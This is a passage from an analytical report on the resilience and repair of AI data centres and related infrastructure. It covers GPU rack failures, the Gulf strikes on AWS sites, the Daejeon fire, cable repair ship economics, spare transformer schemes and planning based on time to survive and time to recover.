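Nvidia's newer NVL72 systems link 72 GPUs in a single liquid-cooled rack. A technician can remove one tray of four GPUs, but a fault in the copper backplane that connects the trays can affect the whole rack. The fast connections between GPUs don't extend beyond the rack, so spares are best kept inside it. An operator who trains on 64 of the 72 GPUs keeps 11% in reserve, compared with about 1% for the pool of separate servers with five-day repairs in the example above.

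In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that the backplane was still unreliable after long testing, that the tools for diagnosing it were poor, and that nobody had completed a large training run on the GB200 version. Operators have since made the racks work at scale. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection used about 10,500 of the later GB300 GPUs for four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks.

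Software fixed 89 of the 99 failures that Reflection recorded during this training. Over 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs, the run achieved 77% goodput, the share of its capacity that went into useful progress. Meta's run on older GPUs achieved 95 to 97%, but the two figures aren't a fair comparison of the hardware, because reinforcement learning depends on many more programs, such as those that run and check the model's attempts, and any of them can cause delays.

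Liquid cooling systems can leak, which adds another kind of repair. Sensor ropes around the racks and pans inside them detect leaks. NVIDIA (2026) explains that staff may then have to stop running jobs, isolate the affected servers, cut the power and close the cooling valves. IT staff and building staff have usually worked separately, so NVIDIA sells software that coordinates them and can respond to a leak at the level of a device, rack, row, room or whole building. If a leak shuts down a row of eight NVL72 racks for a day, the data centre loses 576 GPU-days, as much as if one four-GPU tray were out of use for 144 days.

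Power failures can be worse still. Some disabled Reflection's whole fleet, and spare GPUs are no use in a building without electricity.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

Drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain at the start of March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, reported structural damage, power loss and, in some places, water damage from firefighting. AWS has three availability zones in each country, each with its own power and network so that one can fail without the others failing.

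AWS's outlook for recovery got steadily worse:

- At first, it expected recovery to take about a day.
- On 30 April, it expected recovery to take several months.
- On 15 September, it said it could not restore data and resources held only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones.

The September statement does not rule out reopening the sites. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS was replacing damaged infrastructure and promised an update on its services "in the coming months". *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (Geo News, 2026) reports that AWS was still trying to restore resources in the other two UAE zones. The permanent loss is therefore of data that customers had not copied elsewhere. Most customers had already resumed work in other regions.

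AWS gave up on the data in only one of its three UAE zones, and the best-supported explanation is that equipment there was destroyed. The zones have the same owner and are in the same country, so the danger, the commercial prospects and the supply of engineers should be much the same for all three. The most likely difference is that this zone's equipment suffered more damage. More crews could not have recovered data from destroyed drives.

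Continuing danger clearly affected repairs in Bahrain. Months after the first attack, cruise missiles hit the site, and Iranian state media called it "destroyed", according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. In March, AWS had reported damage to only one facility in Bahrain. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that by September the damage spanned several zones and exceeded what AWS's services could withstand. A later strike can undo repairs, as at a Ukrainian substation, and the threat of one gives contractors a reason to stay away. AWS has not published how many working days its crews lost to the danger.

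It is harder to judge how much commercial choice affected the pace of repairs. Once most customers had moved, AWS had less to gain from a quick repair, and it could earn money sooner by installing scarce servers somewhere safer. It was not short of money, as it planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. AWS said it remained committed to customers in both countries, but that would be more convincing with a firm reopening date, which it had not given in September.

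The Gulf strikes are good evidence that data centres can take many months to restore, but there is almost no public evidence on whether a lack of crews or parts was the reason. A shortage of switchgear or specialist engineers would explain a wait of several months, but rebuilding a damaged structure would explain it equally well. AWS could settle the question by publishing when each site became safe to enter, when it ordered replacement equipment and when that equipment arrived.

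### The Daejeon fire

Recovery can be slow even in peacetime. On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the South Korean government's main data centre in Daejeon while workers were preparing to move backup batteries away from the servers. Firefighters took about 22 hours to put the fire out. The centre shut down hundreds of government systems, including postal banking and online civil services.

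Officials first counted 647 lost systems and later corrected the number to 709. The inventory software was also offline, so for nearly two weeks the repairers had no full list of what to restore.

The fire directly destroyed 96 systems. The government initially expected to need about four weeks to rebuild them at another centre, in Daegu. Staff had restored fewer than a fifth of all systems after one week, about 30% after two, roughly half after three and a half, and about 95% after six. The last few took until late December.

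Most of the lost systems had not burned, but staff could not restart them immediately. Soot had spread to neighbouring server rooms, and specialists had to clean the equipment before anyone could safely power it up, as at the Renesas chip factory in 2021. Power and cooling also had to be restored first. Some intact systems relied on storage or software in the burned room. Officials had planned to move all the destroyed systems to Daegu, but they rebuilt many of them in Daejeon on new equipment instead.

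The government had around 800 people working on the recovery, so it had enough staff overall. More cleaning specialists might have saved some days in the first weeks. A complete inventory kept elsewhere and working copies of the main systems would probably have saved more time.

As in the Gulf, repair could not recover everything. The fire destroyed a storage service that held 858 terabytes of civil servants' files. The government had no outside backup, which officials blamed on the system's size.

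South Korea's government had every reason to hurry and was working in a safe, wealthy country, but it needed about three months to recover fully from the Daejeon fire, which burned part of one building. A recovery time of six months or more for several bombed sites in the Gulf is therefore not evidence that Amazon was needlessly slow.

### Technicians, generators and chillers

In annual surveys by the Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres, about half of data-centre operators have reported trouble finding qualified job candidates. These surveys don't measure how long broken servers wait for repair.

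A rough calculation suggests that routine repairs need few people. A site with 100,000 GPUs has about 12,500 eight-GPU servers. At IBM's failure rate of 2 to 5% a month, about 8 to 21 servers would need repair each day. If each repair takes three hours of hands-on work, three to eight technicians could do the work in an eight-hour shift. Round-the-clock cover would take more people, but the team would still be small for a site that costs billions of dollars. A shortage is more likely among the manufacturers' specialists, as Microsoft's experience suggests.

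After a fire or a flood, the same site could need far more people at once. If each of the 12,500 servers needs three hours of cleaning and testing, 100 technicians would take about 47 days. An operator can bring in staff who know the equipment from its other sites, so companies with many similar data centres have an advantage.

A data centre's power and cooling equipment can take longer to replace than its servers. In 2025, buyers commonly waited a year or more for large diesel generators and for switchgear, the cabinets of switches and breakers that distribute power. Chillers, which cool the water or air for the servers, usually came sooner but still took months. Operators who need replacements compete for this equipment with the builders of new data centres.

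Companies rent out generators and chillers on trailers, so a long lead time does not have to mean a long outage. A rental also restores redundancy sooner. Suppose a data centre needs ten chillers and has eleven, and each has a 2% chance a year of a failure that only a new unit can fix. After one fails, the chance of losing another before the spare capacity is restored is about 14% if the new unit takes 40 weeks to arrive, but 0.4% if a rented chiller can take over within a week.

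Switchgear is harder to replace temporarily, because manufacturers build it for a particular site and it connects to almost everything else. A fire in it can cut power to servers, chillers and pumps even when the grid and the generators still work. Rented generators cannot restore that power until electricians build a temporary connection around the damage.

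## Who pays for repair capacity that is idle most of the time

A rental company can afford to own generators and chillers because customers also hire them in ordinary years. Much other repair capacity has few customers between disasters. Suppose a ship costs $15 million a year to keep ready, and a disaster that needs it happens once every 50 years. Keeping the ship ready costs an average of $750 million per disaster, so it is worth having only if it prevents at least that much loss. Even if it does, its owner could go bankrupt, because recovering the money would mean charging $750 million for one job during a crisis, which governments would probably prevent.

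Owners also benefit from spares that others pay for. In the earlier transformer example, ten utilities needed 20 spares if each kept its own stock and four if they shared. At an assumed $5 million per transformer, sharing cuts the cost to each utility from $10 million to $2 million. A utility does better still by paying nothing, provided the others would lend it a spare in an emergency, but if all ten reason this way, nobody buys any spares.

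The ships, factories and electricians needed for repairs can often earn more by building new assets. Offshore wind farms and power links between countries are driving growth in the cable-ship fleet, according to Tinsley, and ships that can do this work often earn more from it than from telecoms cables. Likewise, a transformer factory with a full order book has no commercial reason to keep a production slot free for an emergency order from a company that isn't already a customer.

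### How cable owners pay for repair ships

Cable owners have had a partial answer since 1965, when they set up the first maintenance zone in the Atlantic. *The Future of Submarine Cable Maintenance* (Constable, Mauldin and Burdette, 2025), a study by the research firms TeleGeography and Infra-Analytics, describes how owners in a zone split the costs. Each owner pays a fixed annual fee, the standing charge, based on its share of the cable in the zone. Standing charges should cover a ship's fixed costs, such as crew, financing and port fees. An owner whose cable breaks also pays a variable charge for the fuel and other running costs of the repair. Owners of undamaged cables therefore pay most of the cost of keeping ships ready, which limits free riding.

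Constable and colleagues estimate that an old ship its operator has largely paid off has fixed costs of $14–16 million a year, or about $40,000 a day. The fixed cost per repair depends on how often cables break. At $15 million per ship, it is about $1 million in the western Pacific, where eight ships make roughly 120 repairs a year, and $1.8 million in the Atlantic, where six ships make only about 50. If the South Pacific's ship has similar costs, its three or so repairs a year come to $5 million each.

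The study uses a generic fee of $100 per kilometre to illustrate the risk of losing customers. At that price, a ship with $15 million of fixed costs needs fees from 150,000 kilometres of cable to cover them. If owners retired 35,000 kilometres, the fall that the study forecasts for the western Atlantic by 2030, a zone would have to charge about $130 per kilometre for the rest. Under a private agreement, the fee would stay the same and the ship's operator would lose $3.5 million a year.

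Most agreements let ships take outside work, such as laying new cable, and the income can reduce the standing charges. When a cable breaks, the ship can leave if the outside work is interruptible. Otherwise, the cable's owners have to wait or find another ship. Most people in the industry support outside work, but owners whose cables are covered by the busy Asian agreements are less keen.

Standing charges cover an old ship much more easily than a new one. A new ship that can both lay and repair cable costs about $150 million. Repaying that over 40 years at 6% interest would add about $10 million a year, raising annual fixed costs from around $15 million to $25 million. Most agreements last five years, and a new ship takes three to five years to build. An operator that orders a ship on signing a contract might receive it just as the contract ends and still have up to 40 years of service to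 finance. Constable and colleagues recommend contracts of at least ten years.

Operators have mostly converted second-hand ships instead. Of the 20 maintenance ships that entered the fleet in the past decade, 70% were conversions, largely of vessels that had served oil and gas fields. One conversion in 2019 cost $38 million in total, but comparable projects in 2025 would have cost $95–130 million because the offshore industry wanted the same hulls.

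### The forecast of 20 new ships

The study projects that by 2040 the amount of cable in the sea will rise by 48% and the number of repairs per year by 36%. According to the study, the industry will need 15 ships to replace those that reach 40 years old, and at least five additional ships in Asia, at a total cost of about $3 billion.

The model starts with the 1.6 million kilometres of cable in service at the end of 2025, adds 1.6 million kilometres of new cable and subtracts about 850,000 kilometres of retired cable. It multiplies the cable in each region by the region's fault rate, which is assumed to fall by about 1% a year. It then calculates how many ships the repairs would require if each ship were busy no more than 60% of the time.

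The 60% limit keeps queues short, but it means paying for ships while they are idle. In the queue model used earlier, with four ships and 20 ship-days per repair, a fault waits about four days on average when the ships are busy 60% of the time and 23 days when they are busy 85% of the time.

The table shows how the study's result changes with its assumptions.

| Change to the assumptions | Repair ships needed worldwide in 2040 |
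|---|---|
| None | 21.7 |
| Cables last 30 years instead of 25 | 22.4 |
| Growth rate of demand for bandwidth is 10% higher | 26.4 |
| Growth rate of demand for bandwidth is 10% lower | 18.6 |
| Higher-capacity cables arrive two years late | 24.1 |
| Fault rate falls half as fast | 24.1 |
| Fault rate falls one and a half times as fast | 19.5 |
| Ships can be busy 70% of the time | 18.6 |

The main result, 21.7 ships, is almost the same as the 22 full-time equivalents under contract today, so the five additional ships are needed mostly because of where the existing ones are located. According to the study, the existing fleet is large enough everywhere except Asia, and the Atlantic could manage with five of its six ships, which are busy only 25 to 40% of the time. Sending the sixth to Asia could save the cost of one new ship, but the companies involved may not agree.

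Panayamadam's figures also imply that faults per kilometre have fallen by about 5% a year since 2013, much faster than the forecast assumes. A fall of 2.6% a year would be enough to keep the number of repairs flat until 2040. The study's caution is reasonable, because past gains from deeper burial may be hard to repeat, especially in crowded Asian waters. But a 36% increase in repairs would be a sharp change from recent years.

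The evidence of a shortage in Asia is also weaker than it appears. Constable and colleagues say that ships in Southeast Asia are often busy more than 80 to 90% of the time, which would explain the region's repair queues. But the Southeast Asian and Yokohama zones both declined to share their data with the study. If the Southeast Asian figure is right, the region is an exception to the earlier conclusion that the world has enough repair ships for an ordinary year.

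The case for the 15 replacements is stronger because the ships' ages are known. Replacement could still be delayed, since six ships in the wider maintenance fleet are already over 40 and two others recently retired at 41 and 42.

The $3 billion is the price of 20 multi-purpose ships. The study prices a ship designed only for maintenance at $105–120 million, so 20 of those would cost $2.1–2.4 billion. Operators prefer multi-purpose ships because they can earn money between repairs, but ships that take other work are more likely to be away laying cable when a fault occurs. With either type of ship, the money would mostly maintain current service levels, and Bryan (2025), in *Current State and Forecasts for Submarine Cable Maintenance*, says it would not improve them.

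Cable owners are divided on whether to pay for faster repairs. In the study's survey, half of them said they would pay more to reduce queues or repair times, 30% would not and 20% were unsure. The survey covered 62 organisations, half of them cable owners, so only about 15 owners said they would pay more. The question named no price, which made it easier to say yes, and half of the owners also said they wanted lower prices.

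The big internet companies could afford to pay. By 2027 they will own or share in about 482,000 kilometres of cable, and Constable and colleagues suggest that they could leave the existing agreements and hire a few ships of their own. At $100 per kilometre, the shared fleet would lose about $48 million a year, and owners with less money would have to make up the difference or accept fewer ships. The researchers stress that no internet company proposed this to them.

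### Would another cable be a better purchase?

An owner who wants fewer outages can buy more redundancy instead of paying for more repair capacity. In Light Reading's *Another telco supply-chain shortage*, published before 2025, consultant Gavin Tully says the largest cloud companies want three to five cables on critical routes so that one failure is not a major problem.

The earlier availability figures support this strategy. With a two-ship fleet and long queues, each cable is available 94.2% of the time. If outages were independent, a country with three such cables would lose them all for less than two hours a year, while a country with two cables and a third repair ship would lose both for about five hours. The third cable also carries paying traffic every day, whereas the third ship spends much of its time in port.

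One repair ship serves every cable in its region, while a new cable mainly helps the places it connects. An ocean crossing can also cost several hundred million dollars, more than a new ship. Another cable is probably the better purchase on a busy route between large markets. For a group of small islands that can't each support a second cable, sharing a nearby ship may be the only affordable option. Wealthy countries have such places too. *The United Kingdom's Subsea Infrastructure* (Malcolm and Chapsos, 2026) found redundancy in the country's networks overall but single points of failure in some island communities.

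Redundancy is least reliable in the disasters for which a country would want a reserve fleet. An earthquake or an attacker can break several cables at once, including the backups, and the outage then lasts until a repair ship arrives. This favours a reserve that costs little in ordinary years, and most existing schemes try to provide one by borrowing ships, crews or equipment that normally do other paid work.

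### Sharing transformers and lending crews

American utilities have run the Spare Transformer Equipment Program (STEP) since 2006, and around 50 of them take part. Each must keep an agreed number of spare transformers and sell them to another member after a qualifying event, so a member can't benefit from the pool without contributing to it.

STEP's weakness is that it can be triggered only when a terrorist attack disables a substation and the president declares an emergency as a result. Hurricanes, earthquakes and ordinary failures don't count. The Metcalf attack did not qualify because the president did not declare an emergency, and no other attack had qualified by 2025.

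Grid Assurance, a company that several large utilities set up in 2016, covers more kinds of disaster, including severe storms, earthquakes and solar storms. Subscribers pay an annual fee towards a central stock of transformers and other equipment, then buy what they need after an event. The fee works much like a cable zone's standing charge. No disaster has yet destroyed enough American transformers to test how either scheme handles many requests at once.

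Differences in design limit how widely spare transformers can be shared. *Solving the Gridlock*, by the American energy research group RMI, counts more than 80,000 types of transformer in use. With common designs, each spare could protect more sites, and factories could more easily build transformers before they have a buyer.

Mutual assistance, in which utilities lend each other repair crews, has been used for much longer. A utility can start the process with just a request, and it pays the borrowed crews' wages, travel and lodging. It pays no standing charge because the crews do ordinary work for their own employers the rest of the time.

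After Hurricane Irma in 2017, about 60,000 workers from across the United States and Canada helped restore power. Florida Power & Light reconnected its 4.4 million affected customers in about ten days. The crews were not the only reason for this speed, because the company had also spent around $3 billion strengthening its grid.

Crews are fairly easy to share because a line worker from Ohio can fix a pole in Florida. But utilities lend only the crews they can spare. A storm that threatens half the country, or a series of attacks on several grids, would keep many crews at home.

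### Reserve ships in the United States, Europe and Britain

Under the US Cable Security Fleet, the government pays the operator of two American-flagged cable ships up to $5 million a year per ship. In return, the operator must make them available in a war or national emergency. The payment is about a third of the fixed costs that Constable and colleagues give for an older ship, so the operator has to earn the rest from commercial work. The ships may therefore be laying cable on the other side of the world when the government needs them.

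No campaign of simultaneous cable cuts has tested the arrangement. In November 2026, Nikolich and Gallo called for a larger budget to expand the fleet and a federal authority with emergency powers to decide which cables to repair first. Such an authority could matter as much as extra ships when many cables break at once.

The European Union is helping to pay for equipment that crews can fit to a ship when they need it. On 16 November 2026, it awarded €9.5 million to Merikarhu, a project in the Baltic Sea, according to the European Commission's *€9.5 million EU support for fast emergency repair*. According to Teige's *EU Funds Backup for Baltic Cable Repairs* (2026), the total budget is about €19 million, and a Finnish government agency will coordinate the work with Swedish and Estonian partners. The total budget is about a fifth of the price of a new maintenance ship.

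The project described in Nordic Defence Sector's *EU funds cable preparedness in the Baltic Sea* (2026) should make at least one ship available to repair both data and power cables when commercial repair capacity is lacking. The equipment will wait in a port or shipyard, and workers must be able to install it on a ship within three days of the ship's arrival. The three days don't include finding a suitable ship or bringing it to port, so a fast response also depends heavily on agreements with shipowners and trained crews.

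Commercial repairers have coped well with single breaks in the Baltic. In November 2024 they restored C-Lion1, a data cable between Finland and Germany, in about ten days. But the Estlink 2 power cable, which broke a month later, was out of service for almost six months. Merikarhu would shorten an outage like that only if a lack of ships or equipment caused the delay, rather than planning or weather.

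A second EU call, with a budget of €40 million, extended the scheme to the Mediterranean and the Atlantic. It closed to applicants on 25 November. No one has yet used any of this equipment to repair a cable in an emergency.

Britain has not arranged a replacement for its only dedicated repair ship, which dates from 1991 and should retire in 2030, according to a Telegraph report relayed by Sputnik in *媒体：英国仅有1艘维修船 水下电缆受损应对能力脆弱* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in making Britain look vulnerable, but the dates fit the usual 40-year service life. In September 2025, a parliamentary committee recommended that the government acquire a repair ship of its own by 2030.

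On 22 October 2026, the UK government began consulting on new laws to protect cables, pipelines and power links (DCMS's *Proposals for new legislation to strengthen the security and resilience* (2026)). The chair of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy (JCNSS) welcomed stronger penalties for damaging cables but did not mention a repair ship (UK Parliament's *JCNSS Chair welcomes stronger punishments for damaging UK’s undersea cable infrastructure* (2026)). Time is short because a new ship ordered at the end of 2026 would arrive between late 2029 and late 2031.

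British cables could still be repaired without the ship, because the Atlantic would probably still have five others. Constable and colleagues estimate that five is enough for the region's usual work, but they advise against removing a ship from Europe, where most of the region's faults occur. The case for a government ship is therefore that Britain would have one nearby and under national control in a crisis. Britain could get part of that benefit by paying a commercial operator a retainer, as the United States does.

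Other governments are considering ships too. A report by the Indian government suggested that an Indian-owned ship would get permits faster, and Japan plans subsidies for its own industry. Each ship adds to the world's repair capacity if it can work abroad. But if governments reserve their ships for their own waters and keep foreign ones out, they will split a shared fleet into small national ones and lose the benefits of pooling.

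### Public money for transformer production

In January 2026, the US Department of Energy received $375 million to strengthen the domestic supply of transformers and other grid equipment. In April, the Trump administration invoked the Defense Production Act, which lets the government support industries vital to national defence, and declared the country's capacity to make grid equipment "dangerously limited". According to RMI, the declaration allows federal purchases and financial support for factories, but Congress may have to provide more money.

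The sum is small relative to the problem. American factories met only 20% of the country's demand for large power transformers in 2025, and Hitachi Energy alone has announced a $1 billion investment in making grid equipment in the United States. Manufacturers remain cautious about expanding because earlier booms ended in busts. American-made transformers also cost an estimated 10 to 25% more than imports, so a new plant could struggle if demand fell.

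More factories would shorten the queue for everyone, including utilities with a failed transformer, but they wouldn't create a reserve. If new projects take all the extra production slots, an emergency order still has to wait.

A government stockpile would be a more direct remedy. In 2017, the Department of Energy advised Congress to support the industry's own sharing schemes instead of creating a federal reserve. RMI has since proposed a "virtual" reserve, in which the government would be a guaranteed buyer. The government could require standard designs and place orders when demand was weak, which would keep factories open between booms. At the assumed price of $5 million each, $375 million would buy about 75 large transformers. As of 2026, the reserve was only a proposal.

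### Training the workers

A spare transformer can sit in a warehouse for years, but skilled workers need regular work and practice. American line workers typically serve apprenticeships of three to four years, and electricians four to five, so an owner who starts hiring trainees after a disaster will get little skilled help from them before the repairs end.

Evidence of worker shortages is widespread but imprecise. In a 2025 survey by the Associated General Contractors of America, about nine in ten construction firms reported difficulty finding workers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects around 80,000 openings for electricians each year over the decade to 2034, although many of these will be to replace people who retire or change jobs. Neither figure measures how long repairs wait for an electrician. According to RMI, makers of grid equipment also call the lack of skilled technical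 workers one of the largest obstacles to expanding production.

Constable and colleagues report that each cable ship needs two full crews, plus extra staff for contingencies. If a crew numbers 50, five additional ships need at least 500 people. Replacement ships can take over existing crews, but someone still has to train successors for those who retire. Cable jointers, who splice the fibres and have to keep up their skills between repairs, are among the hardest to find. Several survey respondents were concerned about the shortage of experienced crews. The study's forecast omits this shortage, so the $3 billion would pay for the ships but not for the people to run them.

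## Planning for the continuity of computing power

Few operators of AI servers can afford their own cable ship or transformer factory, so most have to wait their turn for repairs. They can still work out in advance how long each wait might last and whether they could keep running until it ended.

Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*, turned this comparison into a planning method for the carmaker Ford. Time to recover (TTR) is how long a broken part of the system takes to return to full function. Time to survive (TTS) is how long the whole system can run without losing performance while that part is out. If recovery takes longer than survival, the operator has a gap:

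gap = TTR − TTS

Redundancy and stocks close the gap by lengthening survival, while spares and faster repair close it by shortening recovery.

The method defers estimating how likely each failure is, which nobody could have done for thousands of Ford's suppliers. A computer model removed one site at a time, found the best response with the remaining stock and suppliers, and calculated the lost production. Of 4,534 sites, 2,773 would have caused Ford no loss if they had failed alone, and 408 would have caused a large loss. Some of the sites that would have caused the largest losses made parts on which Ford spent relatively little.

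Simchi-Levi and colleagues advise starting with survival times, because a company can calculate them largely from its own records. Recovery estimates come from suppliers, who may be too optimistic. AI operators also have reason to be cautious about such estimates, since Amazon at first expected its damaged Gulf data centres to recover in about a day.

One well-known forecast supports the method. *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (Purdue University, 2026) recounts that in February 2020, Simchi-Levi and a colleague predicted that the pandemic would force thousands of American and European factories to slow or stop in mid-March. Many did, but this is fairly weak evidence, because some closed to protect their workers rather than for lack of parts, and because Purdue employs Simchi-Levi.

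### Survival and recovery times for an AI data centre

The table applies the test to six things an AI data centre depends on. Most of the recovery times come from the outages and surveys in earlier sections. The four-year wait for a transformer is RMI's upper figure.

| Dependency | Time to survive | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Grid supply | Minutes on batteries, then until the generators fail or run out of fuel | Under 19 hours (Spain and Portugal) to almost 11 months (Puerto Rico) |
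| Main transformer | No fixed limit if others can carry the load; otherwise as for grid supply | 128 weeks on average for a new one, up to four years; no firm figure for installing a spare |
| Cooling | No firm figure; probably minutes at full load | Months for a new chiller; no firm figure for repairs |
| Accelerators | Until the spares run out; zero for a synchronous run without spares | Minutes for a restart; 12 to 116 hours on average to replace a server at Microsoft |
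| Cable route | No fixed limit with enough capacity on other routes; zero without another route | One to three weeks for a typical repair, over four months in the Red Sea |
| New chip supply | Months, depending on stocks and on how much growth the operator can give up | Two days (most of TSMC) to about five months (Renesas); no case of several leading fabs |

Grid power has the widest range of outage lengths, and no practical fuel tank would cover the longest. Two days of fuel would have carried a site through the Iberian blackout, but not through the outage after the December 2022 attack in Moore County, North Carolina. Gunfire there damaged two substations, and about 45,000 people lost power for nearly five days, according to HSToday's *Interdependency*.

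There is the least evidence about cooling failures, although they probably leave an operator the least time to react. In October 2023, a cooling fault at one data centre stopped more than 2.5 million payments and cash-machine transactions at two banks, according to Singapore Law Watch. An operator could measure how long its own site would keep running after a cooling failure by switching off some of the cooling during a planned test.

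### A campus with three transformers

Suppose a campus has three transformers, needs two of them to run at full load, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a year. If one fails, the campus carries on. If another fails before the replacement arrives, the campus loses half its power. With a 128-week (2.46-year) wait, the yearly rate of such overlapping failures is roughly

3 × 0.01 × 2 × 0.01 × 2.46 = 0.0015

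or about once in 680 years. If workers can install a spare in four weeks, the overlap happens about once in 22,000 years.

The overlap would also be shorter. On average the second failure comes halfway through the wait, so the campus would run at half power for about 64 weeks in the first case and two weeks in the second. Making replacement 32 times faster therefore cuts the expected loss of power about 1,000-fold.

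The 22,000-year figure assumes that another spare is always in stock. If the campus owns only one spare and needs 128 weeks to replace it, two more transformers could fail in the meantime. Including that possibility lowers the figure to about 10,000 years, which is still far better than 680.

The risk of a single fire or flood destroying all three transformers removes most of this advantage. If such a flood came once in 200 years on average, the campus would lose power about once in 155 years without a spare and once in 198 years with one. If the owner had stored the spare out of the flood's reach, it could still restore half the load in four weeks.

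Distance protects equipment only from local hazards. In July 2022, two separate data centres serving one British hospital trust failed in the same heatwave. *Data centres*, a UK government policy paper, reports that the failure took down most clinical IT systems at three hospitals. Each centre may have been a reasonable backup in case of a fire at the other, but both depended on cooling during the same heatwave.

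### Different protection for inference and training

Inference, running a trained model to answer requests, is the easier workload to move. If a company spreads inference evenly over n regions and wants the remaining regions to handle the full load after losing one, it can use at most (n − 1)/n of its capacity in normal times. This is 67% with three regions and 80% with five.

Accelerators used for training can supply some of that reserve. Suppose a company uses 60% of its accelerators for inference and 40% for training, spread evenly over four regions. Losing one region leaves 75% of the accelerators, enough to serve every user if the company cuts training from 40% to 15%. The training accelerators would have to be able to run the inference software, and the company would need copies of its models and user data in the other regions. Laws that keep data in one country could also prevent the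 move.

A training run can stop and resume from its last checkpoint, provided that a copy of the checkpoint survives elsewhere. The 100,000-GPU site described earlier has about $2.4 billion of servers. If they last four years, an idle day wastes about $1.6 million of their value. Backup generators for the whole site might cost $150 million, assuming it uses 150 megawatts and generators cost $1 million per megawatt. If the generators last 20 years and prevent a one-day stoppage every five years, they cost $37.5 million for each day saved.

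On these assumptions, pausing is much cheaper unless a day's delay costs the company far more than the idle hardware. A company racing a competitor might think a delay costs that much. Even a site that plans to pause needs some backup power to save its work, shut down safely and protect its storage.

On-site power plants can keep a site running through a longer grid outage, but they need repair capacity of their own. Suppose a site needs 10 gas turbines running, and each is out of service 5% of the time for maintenance or repair, independently of the others. With 12 turbines, the site would be short of power for about seven days a year. With 14, the shortage would fall to about four hours.

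Replacement turbines and transformers can both take two to five years to arrive, according to HSToday. RAND also describes supply-chain weaknesses in the equipment for on-site and off-grid power. Generating power on site therefore replaces dependence on the local grid with dependence on turbine makers, their engineers and a fuel supply.

Stored spares suit both training and inference, because neither can run without a transformer or a cooling pump. Palm's theorem gives the number of spares to keep, but owners may find them increasingly hard to buy. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) models American demand for transformers, inverters and related equipment. In its high-growth scenario, supply falls about 28.5% short by 2030.

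In the model, copper runs short first, starting in 2027. Data-centre transformers contain about 280 tonnes of it per gigavolt-ampere, compared with 66 for conventional ones. The model's production estimates are based on the supply of materials rather than on factory slots, so the 28.5% figure is a rough warning, but it gives owners a reason to order spares early.

Priority service contracts, in which a manufacturer promises to send engineers to a customer first, work best for isolated faults. Suppose a storm damages ten sites, three teams are available, and each repair takes five days. Sites wait an average of six days for repairs to begin. If only one site had a priority contract, its repair would begin immediately, but if all ten had one, the average wait would still be six days. Simchi-Levi and colleagues point out a similar problem with backup suppliers, which become congested when many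 companies turn to them at once.

### Is there enough compute elsewhere?

Most Amazon customers affected by the Gulf strikes moved to other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*. This is some evidence that customers can find capacity elsewhere, but Amazon has not published how many moved or how much computing they needed. Many probably ran ordinary websites and databases, which don't need scarce accelerators.

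Losing one of the largest concentrations of data centres would be much harder to absorb. PJM, the largest American grid operator, serves about 10 gigawatts of large computing loads (PJM, 2026). The United Kingdom has about 2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026). Singapore has more than 1.6 gigawatts. Even if every data centre in both countries were idle and had the right chips, they could replace only a little over a third of PJM's large computing load.

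Spare capacity helps only customers who have prepared to use it. After a fire at a Paris data centre in April 2023, some Google Cloud customers lost service for weeks, according to Singapore Law Watch, even though Google had data centres in many other places. A company that may need thousands of accelerators at short notice should reserve them in advance and practise moving its work to them. Otherwise it will be competing for them with the other customers from the failed region.

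### How long accelerators would last without new ones

If new chips stopped arriving, the number of working accelerators would fall as they broke. With a constant yearly loss rate r, the share left after t years is

share left = (1 − r)^t

There is no good public estimate of r for the world's accelerators, so the table uses three assumed rates.

| Yearly loss | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years | Time until 10% are gone |
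|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 94% | 90% | 5.2 years |
| 6% | 94% | 83% | 73% | 1.7 years |
| 17% | 83% | 57% | 39% | 7 months |

The 6% rate matches the earlier example of a world with 10 million accelerators. The 17% rate comes from treating each of the 419 interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run as the loss of one GPU. That is too high for the chips in that run, since restarting fixes many faults, but older accelerators might fail more often.

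The survival time depends heavily on what the operator counts as a failure. If the operator can tolerate a 10% loss, its survival time is at least seven months at all three rates, which is longer than any of the single-factory recoveries described earlier. If it has promised customers rapid growth, it falls short as soon as the chips already on their way run out.

Losing the supply of spare parts as well would considerably shorten the time the servers could keep running. At IBM's failure rate of 2 to 5% a month, 22 to 46% of the servers would be out of use after a year if nobody could repair them. Technicians could slow the decline by taking working parts from broken servers. For example, eight servers that have each lost one of their eight GPUs contain enough working GPUs for seven complete servers.

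### Vetting repair staff and parts

Repairers need access to a data centre's most sensitive equipment. A dishonest technician could steal a drive that holds a valuable model or install a part that someone has tampered with. But each security check delays recovery after a disaster.

The obvious remedy is to vet people before they are needed. HSToday suggests that data centres learn from the mandatory standards for American utilities, which cover staff and training, supply chains, physical security and recovery plans. It also recommends that data centres and utilities name the people responsible for security, stay in direct contact and practise responding to emergencies together.

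A list of vetted repairers soon goes out of date. If 20% of a contractor's staff leave each year, only 64% of those on a two-year-old list will still work there. The operator can escort unvetted workers in areas such as the cooling plant and keep the vetted ones for the server rooms, but the operator might not have enough escorts after a large fire.

Security measures can reduce the supply of spare parts. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the UK government was considering a ban on essential services buying from risky vendors. A ban could keep out equipment with hidden weaknesses, but would leave operators with fewer sources of spares. Operators could limit the harm by testing and approving a second supplier before they need it. Similarly, destroying failed drives instead of returning them protects data but leaves fewer repaired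 drives for the spare pool.

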